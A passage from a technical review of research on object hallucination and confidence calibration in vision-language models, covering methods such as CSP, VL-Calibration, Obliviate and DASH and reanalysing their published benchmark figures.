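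The model receives the altered picture, the question and the answer, and rates how certain it is about "the model's answer". Zhao and colleagues used this third-person wording because models tended to give inflated ratings when asked about their own answers. In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the target number $c$.

The second stage uses SimPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the model. The preferred response is $c$ and the rejected response is $100\%-c$. Each gets a score $s$, which is its average log probability per token multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and the loss is:

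$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(c)-s(100\%-c)-\lambda\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the margin by which the preferred response should be favoured over the rejected one. If the target is 80%, training pushes the model away from answering 20%. If the target is 50%, the two responses are identical, so the pair provides no training signal. The pairs never directly penalise answering 100% when the target is 60%, even though the method aims to reduce this kind of overconfidence.

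### CSP's results

The table shows ECE for stated confidence before and after training, followed by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how often the correct candidate answer gets the highest stated confidence, not how often the model answers the question correctly.

| Model | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | AMBER attributes | AMBER relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
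| Qwen-VL (2023), ECE | 0.570 → 0.423 | 0.525 → 0.429 | 0.548 → 0.441 | 0.473 → 0.416 | 0.442 → 0.367 |
| Accuracy | 25% → 67% | 30% → 67% | 27% → 61% | 37% → 69% | 10% → 60% |
| Qwen2-VL (2024), ECE | 0.412 → 0.405 | 0.477 → 0.417 | 0.477 → 0.395 | 0.469 → 0.395 | 0.442 → 0.400 |
| Accuracy | 11% → 71% | 4% → 69% | 4% → 72% | 13% → 78% | 3% → 65% |
| InternVL2 (2024), ECE | 0.070 → 0.064 | 0.133 → 0.089 | 0.185 → 0.129 | 0.250 → 0.225 | 0.309 → 0.293 |
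| Accuracy | 78% → 79% | 71% → 79% | 66% → 78% | 41% → 72% | 23% → 79% |
| Phi-3.5-vision (2024), ECE | 0.180 → 0.095 | 0.377 → 0.227 | 0.379 → 0.240 | 0.395 → 0.288 | 0.342 → 0.331 |
| Accuracy | 48% → 69% | 28% → 69% | 28% → 64% | 25% → 54% | 19% → 40% |

ECE fell in all 20 comparisons, but it was still around 0.4 for both Qwen models. InternVL2's change on POPE's random setting is too small to interpret. Because of POPE's label errors, even a perfect model that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of about 0.05 on that setting.

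An accuracy of 4% between two answers is far below chance. The untrained Qwen2-VL probably gave "yes" and "no" the same high rating, with ties counted as wrong. That would also explain its ECE, since a model that rates both answers at 95% when only one is correct has a gap of 0.45 between its confidence and its accuracy. Much of the rise in this accuracy may therefore come from learning to rate the two answers differently.

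Even after training, Qwen2-VL's ratings favoured the correct answer only 72% of the time in the adversarial setting. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the same model answered 87% of the questions in that setting correctly when asked them directly.

Accuracy on the questions themselves mostly held up. On MME, it rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points for three models and fell by 0.2 for Phi-3.5-vision. On AMBER's attribute questions, it went from 78.2% to 80.3% after SFT and 80.9% after SimPO. The published precision and recall show what changed at each stage:

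| AMBER attributes | Original | After SFT | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.2% | 77.2% | 87.0% |
| True negative rate (calculated) | 83% | 83% | 75% |

SFT raised recall without a tradeoff, whereas SimPO mainly made the model more likely to answer "yes". Training on absent objects usually has the opposite effect. On relation questions, the two stages together raised accuracy from 70.1% to 73.6% and recall from 68.6% to 80.8%.

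Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL with parts of the method removed. SFT alone improved calibration moderately, and SimPO alone barely improved it. Training on the original dataset without noise didn't help. Adding noise to the whole image instead of the object didn't help either, so the location of the noise seems to matter.

### How a hidden object differs from an absent one

A model asked whether a kitchen photograph shows a refrigerator should answer "no" with high confidence if the photograph is clear and there isn't one, but it should be unsure if noise covers the refrigerator. Training only on clear examples with definite answers gives a model little practice with obscured objects, and it could learn to treat an object it can't make out as absent.

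A model trained on definite answers can still learn intermediate probabilities, because SFT pushes its probability of "Yes" towards the share of similar-looking training cases in which the object is present. CSP instead sets the target confidence from the number of noise steps, so answers with a 60% target are not necessarily right 60% of the time.

The noise hides the object faster in the early steps than in the later ones. If all the steps together leave 1% of the original signal, the first half leaves 10%, not 50%. The target of 0% confidence is also wrong for a yes-or-no question about a completely hidden object. If 70% of similar kitchens have a refrigerator, confidence in "yes" should fall to 70%, because 0% would mean the refrigerator is certainly absent.

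Making confidence respond to damaged images doesn't necessarily calibrate it, as Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-VL-7B for being more confident with a clean image than with a noisy one, and more confident when right than when wrong. Their confidence score uses token probabilities averaged over the whole response. On Math-Vision, noise lowered this score by 1.39 after training, compared with 0.32 before. But expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images only fell from 0.646 to 0.622, and the rise in accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4% could account for that whole improvement.

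### VL-Calibration: separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A model can misread an image, or read it correctly and then reason badly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a separate confidence for each step. The model describes what it sees, reasons about it, answers, and then rates both the description and the reasoning from 0 to 10. With the ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

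$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}}$$

Low confidence in one step lowers the combined score more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.45 instead of 0.6.

Training uses reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and good calibration. The calibration reward is $-(\Phi-y)^2$, where $\Phi$ is the model's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives the highest expected reward.

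The visual rating needs its own target, but the training data have no labels for whether a description is correct. Xiao and colleagues (not the team behind *FINER*) estimate one from the model itself. They hide 80% of the image patches and measure how much the token probabilities in the description change, $D_{\text{KL}}$. They also measure how spread out those probabilities are with the full image, $H$. The visual certainty score is:

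$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H$$

The score is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model strongly favours particular words. It is rescaled to between 0 and 1 and used as the target for visual confidence. The score had an AUROC of 0.746 for detecting descriptions that another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged incorrect, so the target is useful but imperfect.

After training on 12,000 examples, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence across 13 benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.401 to 0.071 for Qwen3-VL-8B (both 2025). Average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7% and from 61.0% to 76.1%, respectively. For the 4B model, the accuracy gain alone would have lowered ECE to about 0.21, assuming the model was overconfident throughout, and changes in its stated confidence account for the rest of the drop.

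By itself, asking for two ratings gave an ECE of 0.164, close to the 0.167 of an existing method that trains a single rating. Adding the visual certainty score lowered ECE to 0.121, and penalising visually uncertain words more heavily in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098.

Most of the benchmarks behind VL-Calibration's large average gain involve mathematics or other reasoning. On A-OKVQA, which has questions about everyday photographs, ECE was already low and barely changed, going from 0.022 to 0.017 for the 4B model and from 0.057 to 0.059 for the 8B model. The average gain is therefore weak evidence of better calibration on ordinary questions about objects.

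Training made stated confidence depend more on having an image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one mathematics test, average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698 for the original 4B model and from 0.834 to 0.218 for the trained model.

### Does stated confidence reflect the model's own reasoning?

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues argued in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model with low expected calibration error (ECE) may still fail to check whether it described the image correctly. It could learn which kinds of questions it usually gets right and base its stated confidence on that. They proposed two versions of a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where the trajectory is the model's description, reasoning and answer.

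**TGS-self** is the model's average stated confidence when it can attend to its own trajectory, minus the average when it can't. **TGS-pair** is its confidence after a good trajectory minus its confidence after one with a single error, which can be in the visual description (such as a wrong count or colour), the reasoning or the answer. For example, if confidence is 0.85 with the correct description and 0.80 with the false one, the score is 0.05. The reported score is the average across the three kinds of error.

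| Average over 10 benchmarks | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 → 0.116 | 0.402 → 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 → 0.764 | 0.561 → 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.079 → −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 → 0.053 | 0.084 → 0.065 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the negative TGS-self scores as a sign that training made confidence less dependent on reasoning. But a score near zero could also occur if reading its own trajectory made a model more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones, since these changes could cancel out in the average. A model that was perfectly calibrated both with and without its trajectory would score exactly zero.

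TGS-pair is stronger evidence, because confidence should clearly fall when a wrong answer replaces a right one. The trained 4B model's average of 0.053 means that such a replacement lowered confidence by at most 16 points, unless the score for another kind of error was negative. Scores were lowest for errors in the visual description. A false detail that doesn't affect the answer may justify only a small drop in overall confidence, but it should lower the visual rating.

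Another test used different versions of the visual description. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original 4B model and in 82–90% for the trained one. For the 8B model, that share rose less, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The calibration gains still have some use despite this objection. The rise in AUROC means that stated confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the models learned to judge a question's difficulty. But a high visual confidence isn't proof that the model has checked its description of the image.

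### What a lower yes-rate implies about calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) can rise or fall when a model's yes-rate drops. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them about objects that are in the image. It says "yes" 70 times, gets 70 answers right and is always 80% confident, so its ECE is 0.10. After training on absent objects, it says "yes" 50 times and gets 84 answers right. If its confidence stays at 80%, its ECE falls to 0.04 and it is slightly underconfident. If its confidence rises to 99% with the same answers, its ECE increases to 0.15. DPO could plausibly cause this rise in confidence, because its loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer grow, even after that answer has become the more likely one.

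The more accurate a model is, the less overconfident it can be on average. At 84% accuracy, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 16 points. A lower yes-rate doesn't set such a limit, because a model can say "no" more often without becoming more accurate.

Training can also shift overconfidence from "yes" answers to "no" answers. Training on Hu and colleagues' targeted negatives appears to have made mPLUG-Owl much more cautious in POPE's adversarial setting, where "no" became its more common answer. By the rates calculated earlier, the accuracy of its "yes" answers rose from 53% to 67%, while that of its "no" answers fell from 66% to 62%. If training also made the model more confident when it said "no", those answers became more overconfident even as yes-bias disappeared.

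*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* describes a change in decoding, with no retraining, that gives "yes" and "no" similar confidence on POPE. This confidence is well calibrated only if each answer is right about as often as the confidence implies.

Measuring this untested effect would take little extra work, because running an open model on POPE already produces the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A useful comparison would report ECE separately for "Yes" and "No" answers, on corrected labels, before and after training. It would also include the original model with rescaled confidence, since Byun's results show that rescaling alone can lower ECE.

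## Control experiments on what the model learns: blank images, masked objects and internal probes

Training on negative instances can raise a model's score without improving its use of the picture, for example by teaching it how wrong answers are usually worded. Some researchers have therefore run control experiments in which they replace the picture with a blank one, cover the object in question, or look in the model's internal activations for information that its answer doesn't reflect.

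### CompHall: wrong details about objects that are present

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained models on hard negatives that never involve an absent object. The benchmark, CompHall, has 2,860 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, counts and relations between parts and wholes. A program generated them from the annotations of COCO and Visual Genome photographs, and nobody checked them by hand. Each question has one correct option and two wrong ones, which are the hard negatives. For "Where is the person relative to the car?", the correct option might be "right of" and the wrong ones "left of" and "above".

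Chodavarapu asked each test question with the real picture and again with a plain gray one. Guessing gets a third of the answers right, so a clearly higher score with the gray picture means the text contains clues to the answer. Part-whole questions contain many such clues. One question about how a man and some pants are related includes the wrong option "The pants is wearing the man", which anyone can reject without the picture. On 500 additional part-whole questions, six models got 66% to 95% right without seeing the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes similar earlier work, in which models confidently answered questions about images they had not received, often correctly.

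Models' errors about positions and attributes are unlikely to be strongly linked to their inventing objects, although hallucination researchers sometimes assume that such errors lead to invented objects. Chodavarapu compared the two kinds of error on 200 images and found a correlation of only −0.05, but the measurement is noisy because each image had few questions.

### A loss that scored the wrong tokens

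The training method gives each candidate answer a score $s$, which is its average log probability per token. With $s^+$ for the correct answer and $s_1^-$ and $s_2^-$ for the wrong ones, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -s^{+} + \frac{0.5}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max\bigl(0,\;0.5 - s^{+} + s_k^{-}\bigr) - 0.3\,\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s_1^-}+e^{s_2^-}}$$

The term $-s^+$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the correct answer. The sum adds a penalty whenever a wrong answer scores within 0.5 of the correct one. The logarithm rewards the model for ranking the correct answer above both wrong ones.

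The first version of the code averaged over the whole input instead of just the answer. About 97% of the scored positions were placeholders that mark where the image goes, and they contributed over 99% of the loss. The three candidate answers share the same image and question, so their averages were almost identical. The typical gap between correct and wrong answers was 0.004, far below the margin of 0.5, so the model learned almost nothing from the wrong options. When Chodavarapu scored only the answer tokens, the gap was 0.83.

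The mistake barely showed on CompHall's own test questions but was obvious on other tests. On CompHall, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) scored 48.5% before the faulty training and 49.2% after it. LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024, also called LLaVA-1.6) dropped from 63.1% to 12.6% on counting questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. Guessing would score about 23% on those questions. LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate on adversarial POPE rose from 0.430 to 0.863.

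### Gains with and without the picture

With the corrected loss, Chodavarapu trained three models, each three times with different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy before and after training.

| Model | CompHall, real picture | CompHall, gray picture | CV-Bench, spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
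| Idefics2-8B (2024) | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

Training raised LLaVA-1.5's score on CompHall by 5.4 points without the picture but only 2.6 points with it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Before training, rewording the prompt had raised the model's accuracy by 10 points. On spatial questions, training raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 48.0% with a gray picture and from 41.2% to 47.3% with the real one, so the real picture no longer helped after training.

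A shortcut in the options could explain part of this. The correct answer and one wrong answer are always opposites, such as "right of" and "left of", while the other wrong answer is on a different axis. A model that learned to discard the odd one out and guess between the other two would get half the questions right, which is close to the observed score of 48%.

LLaVA-NeXT, by contrast, seems to have learned something visual. Having the real picture raised its accuracy on spatial questions by 9.5 points before training and by 14 to 18 points afterwards.

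The results on CV-Bench are more encouraging. Its spatial questions have two options, and Chodavarapu asked each one with the options in both orders, then averaged the results. This matters because a model can favour the first option whatever it contains. In the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large, at 6.7 points, and Idefics2's almost disappeared. With the gray picture, accuracy stayed between 49% and 59% in all the models, so the gains depended on the image. (The gray picture was no use as a control for CV-Bench's counting questions, because untrained models often answered "0", which is almost never correct.)

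Most of the gain depended on spatial training questions. Training only on spatial questions raised CV-Bench accuracy by 6.9, 24.3 and 4.9 points in the three models, while training on the other types raised it by 0.0, 3.3 and 2.3 points. The gain also extended beyond the correct answers used in training. When these were all "left" or "right", LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on above-or-below questions still rose by 13.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all spatial questions.

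But the improvement mostly disappeared when the test format changed. On VSR, which has true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the only clear gain was 3 points, by LLaVA-NeXT after training on spatial questions alone. LLaVA-1.5 lost 3 points after training on all four types because it answered "true" more than 90% of the time.

### Why the yes-rate rose

CompHall training made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "yes" more often on POPE. These are the results on 444 adversarial questions, with the false-alarm rate calculated from recall and the yes-rate:

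| | Before training | Full loss | SFT on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 0.430 | 0.617 | 0.588 |
| Object recall | 74.8% | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| Precision | 86.9% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 11.2% | 34.7% | 31.6% |

Recall rose by 13.9 points, but precision fell by 15.0 and the false-alarm rate tripled. By the usual formulas, the criterion $c$ moved from +0.27 to −0.41, so the model answered "yes" on weaker evidence. Its sensitivity $d'$ fell from 1.88 to 1.60, though a difference that size could be chance on so few questions.

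SFT on the correct answers alone produced about 85% of the rise in the yes-rate, so the terms that use wrong options were not the main cause. A more likely cause is that every training question asks about objects that are in the picture, so no correct answer ever denies that something is there. For example, lowering the probability of "left of" teaches a model that the person isn't to the left of the car, but both are still present. The all-positive version of LRV-Instruction had a similar effect, with the trained model accepting 95% of false instructions. Wrong options about present objects evidently can't replace examples answered "no" if a model needs to learn to reject absent ones.

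The wrong options also added little on CompHall itself, where SFT alone scored 51.3% and the full loss scored 51.5% with the same seed. In *FINER*, rejected answers seemed to matter much more, since DPO did far better than SFT. However, *FINER*'s pairs include explicit rejections, and the two experiments also differ in losses and learning rates.

### POPEv2: covering objects in training photographs

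A blank image removes all the visual evidence, while covering a single object keeps the rest of the scene, including whatever suggests that the object should be there. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, by several of POPE's developers, uses object covering to build a new test, POPEv2.

The test uses 500 photographs from COCO's 2017 training set, which many models have trained on. In a copy of each photograph, a black rectangle covers one object, and people confirmed that the object was no longer visible. The object had to take up between 5% and 25% of the image, so it was neither trivial nor most of the scene. The model answers "Is there a ... in the image?" for both the original and the covered version, which gives 1,000 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no".

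LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 95.4% of the objects in the original images but correctly answered "no" for only 49.0% of those that were covered. In the Qwen2-VL family (2024), the true negative rate fell as model size increased, from 94.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 77.8% for the 7B and 64.2% for the 72B.

The developers attribute these errors to "training bias", or false associations that a model learned from its training images. As evidence, they report that LLaVA-1.5 got a higher F1 on covered images from COCO's validation set, which they treat as unseen, than on covered training images. The two sets contain different photographs and objects, though, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

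### Probes for a missing dog

The POPEv2 paper also tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, encode that an object is missing even when the model answers "yes". It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these vectors. If a probe can predict from the vectors whether a dog is in the picture, they contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

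In an experiment described in the preprint's appendix, the developers collected 7,000 ordinary COCO images, half of them with dogs, and trained probes on hidden states from several parts of the model. They then tested the probes on 177 images in which a black rectangle covered the dog. In the last layer, a probe on the image's hidden states correctly classified 94.9% of these images (168) as having no dog, while the model's own output was right for 80.8% (143). Probes on earlier parts of the model were more accurate, at up to 100%.

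The developers conclude that the bias lies mainly in the output layer. That layer's preference for "Yes" over "No" is also a weighted sum:

$$\ell(\text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{No}) = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})^{\top} h$$

Here $\ell$ is the score of each token, $h$ is the hidden state at the last position, and the $w$ are rows of the output layer's weights. If a probe on $h$ could detect the dog's absence but the model's output didn't reflect it, the problem would be in the weights. But the probes used an average over many positions, while the output layer receives only the last one, so the probes may have picked up information from other positions that never reached the output layer.

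The dog is also covered in all 177 test images, so the right answer is always "no" and the test can't separate sensitivity from threshold. The probe was trained on equal numbers of images with and without dogs, whereas LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" on this kind of test. A stricter threshold for "yes" might therefore close the 14-point gap without changing what the output layer extracts from the hidden state. Dogs may also be unusually easy, because the model correctly answered "no" for 81% of covered dogs but only 49% of covered objects overall.

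### Obliviate: unlearning in the output layer

Based on the probe results, the same researchers developed Obliviate, a method that changes only the output layer. The model first describes images from its own training data, and a program compares the descriptions with the reference captions to find invented objects. For each one, it extracts the surrounding phrase, such as ", and a dining table". Training then lowers the probability of these phrases, while ordinary training on correct answers limits damage to the model's other abilities:

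$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(\text{correct answers}) + \alpha \sum \log p(\text{invented phrases})$$

The loss keeps falling without limit as an invented phrase becomes less likely, so $\alpha$ has to be small. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, LLaVA-1.5-7B sometimes repeated itself. The output layer has 0.13 billion parameters, about 2% of the model. In the same kind of training on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, updating only the output layer raised POPEv2 F1 from 81.9 to 83.4, but updating all the weights lowered it to 80.4, and using LoRA lowered it to 77.6.

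For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Obliviate raised the true negative rate on POPEv2 from 49.0% to 84.2%. The published results don't include recall after training, but it follows from the other figures. The paper reports a balance offset of −1.1, meaning that the model answered "yes" to 48.9% of the questions. As half the questions are about visible objects and half about covered ones, the yes-rate is the average of recall and the false-alarm rate:

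$$\text{recall} = 2 \times 48.9\% - (100\% - 84.2\%) = 82.0\%$$

Recall therefore fell from 95.4% to 82.0%. These values also reproduce the reported F1 of 82.91. (Another table in the paper gives the offset as −0.30, but that would imply an F1 of about 83.9.)

The same calculation works for the other six models. In this table, recall after training and all values of $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the published figures.

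| Model | Object recall | True negative rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 1.66 → 1.92 | −0.86 → +0.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 94.4% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 77.4% | 1.61 → 1.74 | −0.78 → −0.12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 92.8% → 85.8% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 1.88 → 1.91 | −0.52 → −0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B (2024) | 94.4% → 91.6% | 65.8% → 70.4% | 2.00 → 1.91 | −0.59 → −0.42 |
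| Qwen2-VL-2B (2024) | 88.4% → 92.2% | 94.2% → 91.6% | 2.77 → 2.80 | +0.19 → −0.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 96.2% → 92.2% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 2.54 → 2.72 | −0.50 → −0.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 1.97 → 2.34 | −0.62 → +0.13 |

Recall fell in six of the seven models. The exception, Qwen2-VL-2B, was the only one that leaned towards "no" before training. In every model $c$ moved closer to zero, so Obliviate mostly reduced the bias towards "yes" or "no". Changes in sensitivity were smaller. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $d'$ rose by 0.26, but each of the two values has a standard error of about 0.1, so even that rise isn't clearly more than chance.

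The same model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.1%. If the evidence has the same spread for visible and covered objects, moving the original model's threshold could have achieved about two-thirds of that gain, raising accuracy to 79.7%. The lost recall would matter to a user, since the objects are not tiny or hidden in a corner and the trained model missed 18% of them in unaltered photographs.

Training on fewer examples seems to have given a better trade-off between rejecting absent objects and recognizing present ones. The main run for LLaVA-1.5-7B used 12,000 descriptions with invented objects and 36,000 other examples. The preprint also reports five runs with only 2,000 such descriptions. In one of them, with 8,000 other examples and $\alpha = 0.02$, the true negative rate was 82.2% and the F1 of 87.4 implies recall of about 91%. That gives a $d'$ of about 2.3, and the other four runs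 come out between 2.1 and 2.2. All five are well above the original model's 1.66, so this kind of training can apparently improve sensitivity. However, the smaller run reduced invented objects in descriptions less than the main run did. After it, 38.0% of descriptions contained one, compared with 34.7% after the main run and 46.7% before training.

None of the published runs trains the output layer only on correct answers, without the invented phrases, so some of Obliviate's effect could come from the ordinary training data.

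### Is a covered object the same as an absent one?

If a woman's hands rest on the edge of a black rectangle, a model might infer that the rectangle hides a laptop, which is a different mistake from inventing a refrigerator in a clear photo of a kitchen. Larger models might do worse on POPEv2 because they make more of these inferences, though nobody has tested this. A model could also answer "no" just because the rectangle looks strange, since ordinary photographs don't contain them.

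The objection applies more to the test scores than to the training results. The probes learned from ordinary photographs and Obliviate from descriptions of them, so neither could have learned to treat a black rectangle as a sign of absence. The fall in recall doesn't depend on the rectangles either, because recall is measured on the original photographs.

An alternative is inpainting, in which software fills the gap with plausible background. *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) used this method to build its test set, and checked that object detectors no longer found the removed objects and that the rest of the image had barely changed.

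*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a method that allows a rough comparison of masking and inpainting. One version trains a model to recognise objects with the background hidden, and to stop answering "yes" when only the background is visible. Before this training, the model falsely answered "yes" for 61% of images with the object removed by masking and 65% with it removed by inpainting. Different versions of PURGE reduced these rates to between 12% and 23%. The share of LLaVA-1.6-7B's descriptions containing an invented object fell from 41.2% to 20.3% after training on masked images, and to 18.3% after training on inpainted ones. The black areas left by masking therefore made little difference in these experiments.

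PURGE's POPE results are less convincing. The best version of Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) confirmed 99.2% of the objects labelled as present in the random setting. Because POPE has label errors for COCO images, a model that made no mistakes would confirm at most about 91%. PURGE's training images come from COCO's 2017 training set, which overlaps with POPE, so the model may have learned the label errors. The baseline is also suspiciously low, since LLaVA-1.6-7B confirmed only 54.5% of present objects before PURGE training.

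### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Inpainting causes a different problem for probes, which may detect traces of the editing. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for 97% of the originals but identified the part as not visible in only 29% of the edited pictures. A linear probe separated edited pictures from originals with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on, compared with 0.82 for the model's answer without reasoning.

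A further control weakens this seemingly strong evidence that the model registers the missing part. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on the area where the part had been and another on an area far away from it. The AUROC was 0.727 for the missing part and 0.734 for the distant area, so the probe may have detected the editing instead of the absence. The dog experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its probes were trained only on unedited pictures.

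Even if a probe detects absence, the model may not use that information when it answers. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) distinguishes detection from use and tests use separately by intervening on the model. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open models a completely black image. Probes distinguished it from a real one with at least 99% accuracy in every model, but the share of questions for which the models still made up an answer ranged from 1% to 99%. Hong and Quan also cite a study that found correct answers in the hidden states of models that had answered wrongly, but replacing those hidden states had no effect on the answers.

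Luo and colleagues tried a more direct test, called steering. They added a fixed vector to Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states, pointing from the average hidden state for original pictures to the average for edited ones. The model then reported 65% of missing parts, up from 28%, and its average accuracy on edited and original pictures rose from 62.6% to 71.7%. But it also wrongly reported 22% of visible parts as missing, up from 3%. These rates give a $d'$ of 1.17, down from 1.33, so accuracy rose because the model's threshold for reporting a part as missing had moved. A fixed vector pushes every answer in the same direction, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model could make better use of the information the probe found.

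Two other studies found a similar mismatch between hidden states and answers. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies neurons that respond strongly when a question names something absent, even when the probability of "No" is low. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen3-VL-8B could separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, including cases where the model had confidently made up an answer. The probes also worked on a dataset they weren't trained on, so they can't have relied only on quirks of the training images.

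A cleaner probe experiment would edit both pictures in each pair, removing the refrigerator from one kitchen and an unrelated object, such as a chair, from the other. Traces of editing would then no longer indicate which picture lacked the refrigerator.

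## Tests on unfamiliar photographs and on questions with false premises

Most of the tests so far use everyday photographs from COCO and ask directly whether an object is there. People also show models other kinds of pictures, and they may ask "What colour is the refrigerator?" when the picture doesn't contain one. A good POPE score does not reliably predict good performance in either situation. PaliGemma 2 (2024, 3 billion parameters) rejects 97.3% of absent objects on POPE but only 40.9% on DASH-B, a test that Augustin and colleagues built from misleading web images. LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) rejects at most about 6% of false premises.

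### How DASH finds misleading images

Where POPE starts from a fixed set of photographs, DASH starts from an object and searches billions of web images for ones that lack it but still make a model report it. The search has three steps:

1. **Writing queries.** A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, describes 50 scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it. A second version of the method, DASH-OPT, turns each description into a generated image. It then adjusts the image generator's inputs over 25 steps, so that the tested model becomes more likely to answer "yes" while an object detector still finds no such object.
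2. **Exploring.** The program retrieves web images that resemble each query. It keeps an image if the model answers "yes" to "Can you see a ... in this image?" and the detector's confidence that the object is there is no higher than 0.1.
3. **Expanding.** Each image that passes becomes a new query for similar images. The program removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters.

DASH-OPT finds errors that a person would be unlikely to predict. PaliGemma (2024) reported a bathtub in pictures of bath bombs and a hockey puck in pictures of stacked oranges. It also reported a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, in mountain landscapes, perhaps because several mountains are named after the bird.

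Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 objects on PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024). It produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. They checked ten of PaliGemma's DASH-OPT images for each object by hand and found that 5.2% contained the object after all and 7.8% were ambiguous.

They also searched COCO and Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs, for the closest matches to some of these images. In the published examples, PaliGemma answered correctly on every match, so a test built from those collections would have missed its errors on the original images.

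The search found more errors for rare objects than for common ones. PaliGemma had been trained on questions about whether objects were present in photographs from OpenImages, the collection used for this comparison. The LLaVA-NeXT models hadn't, but they showed the same pattern, so gaps in PaliGemma's training questions can't fully explain it.

### DASH-B

For the DASH-B benchmark, Augustin and colleagues pooled the images from all three models and kept those that also fooled two stronger ones, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Two people then confirmed that the object was missing. The test covers 70 objects, with 1,341 misleading images and the same number of Flickr photographs in which the object is clearly visible. These are some of the results on Augustin and colleagues' leaderboard:

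| Model (all 2024) | Object recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96.9% | 10.4% |
| PaliGemma-3B (used in the search) | 97.7% | 26.4% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 96.8% | 40.9% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 97.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 77.0% |

The true negative rates can't be used to estimate how often a model would be wrong about ordinary web photographs, because each misleading image was included only if several models got it wrong. PaliGemma 2 wasn't one of those models, but its predecessor PaliGemma was, and the two may share many errors. The recall figures also overstate how well models find objects in general, because the objects in the test are easy to see. A model could lose much of its ability to find small objects without its DASH-B recall changing.

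### Training PaliGemma on the images that misled it

Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on its own errors. For each object, they used 200 misleading images with the answer "no" and 400 images of the object with the answer "yes". They held out one cluster of misleading images per object to test whether the model generalized to clusters it had not trained on.

In the first run, all the positive images came from a web search. In the second, the positive images for Objects365's categories came from that dataset's training photographs.

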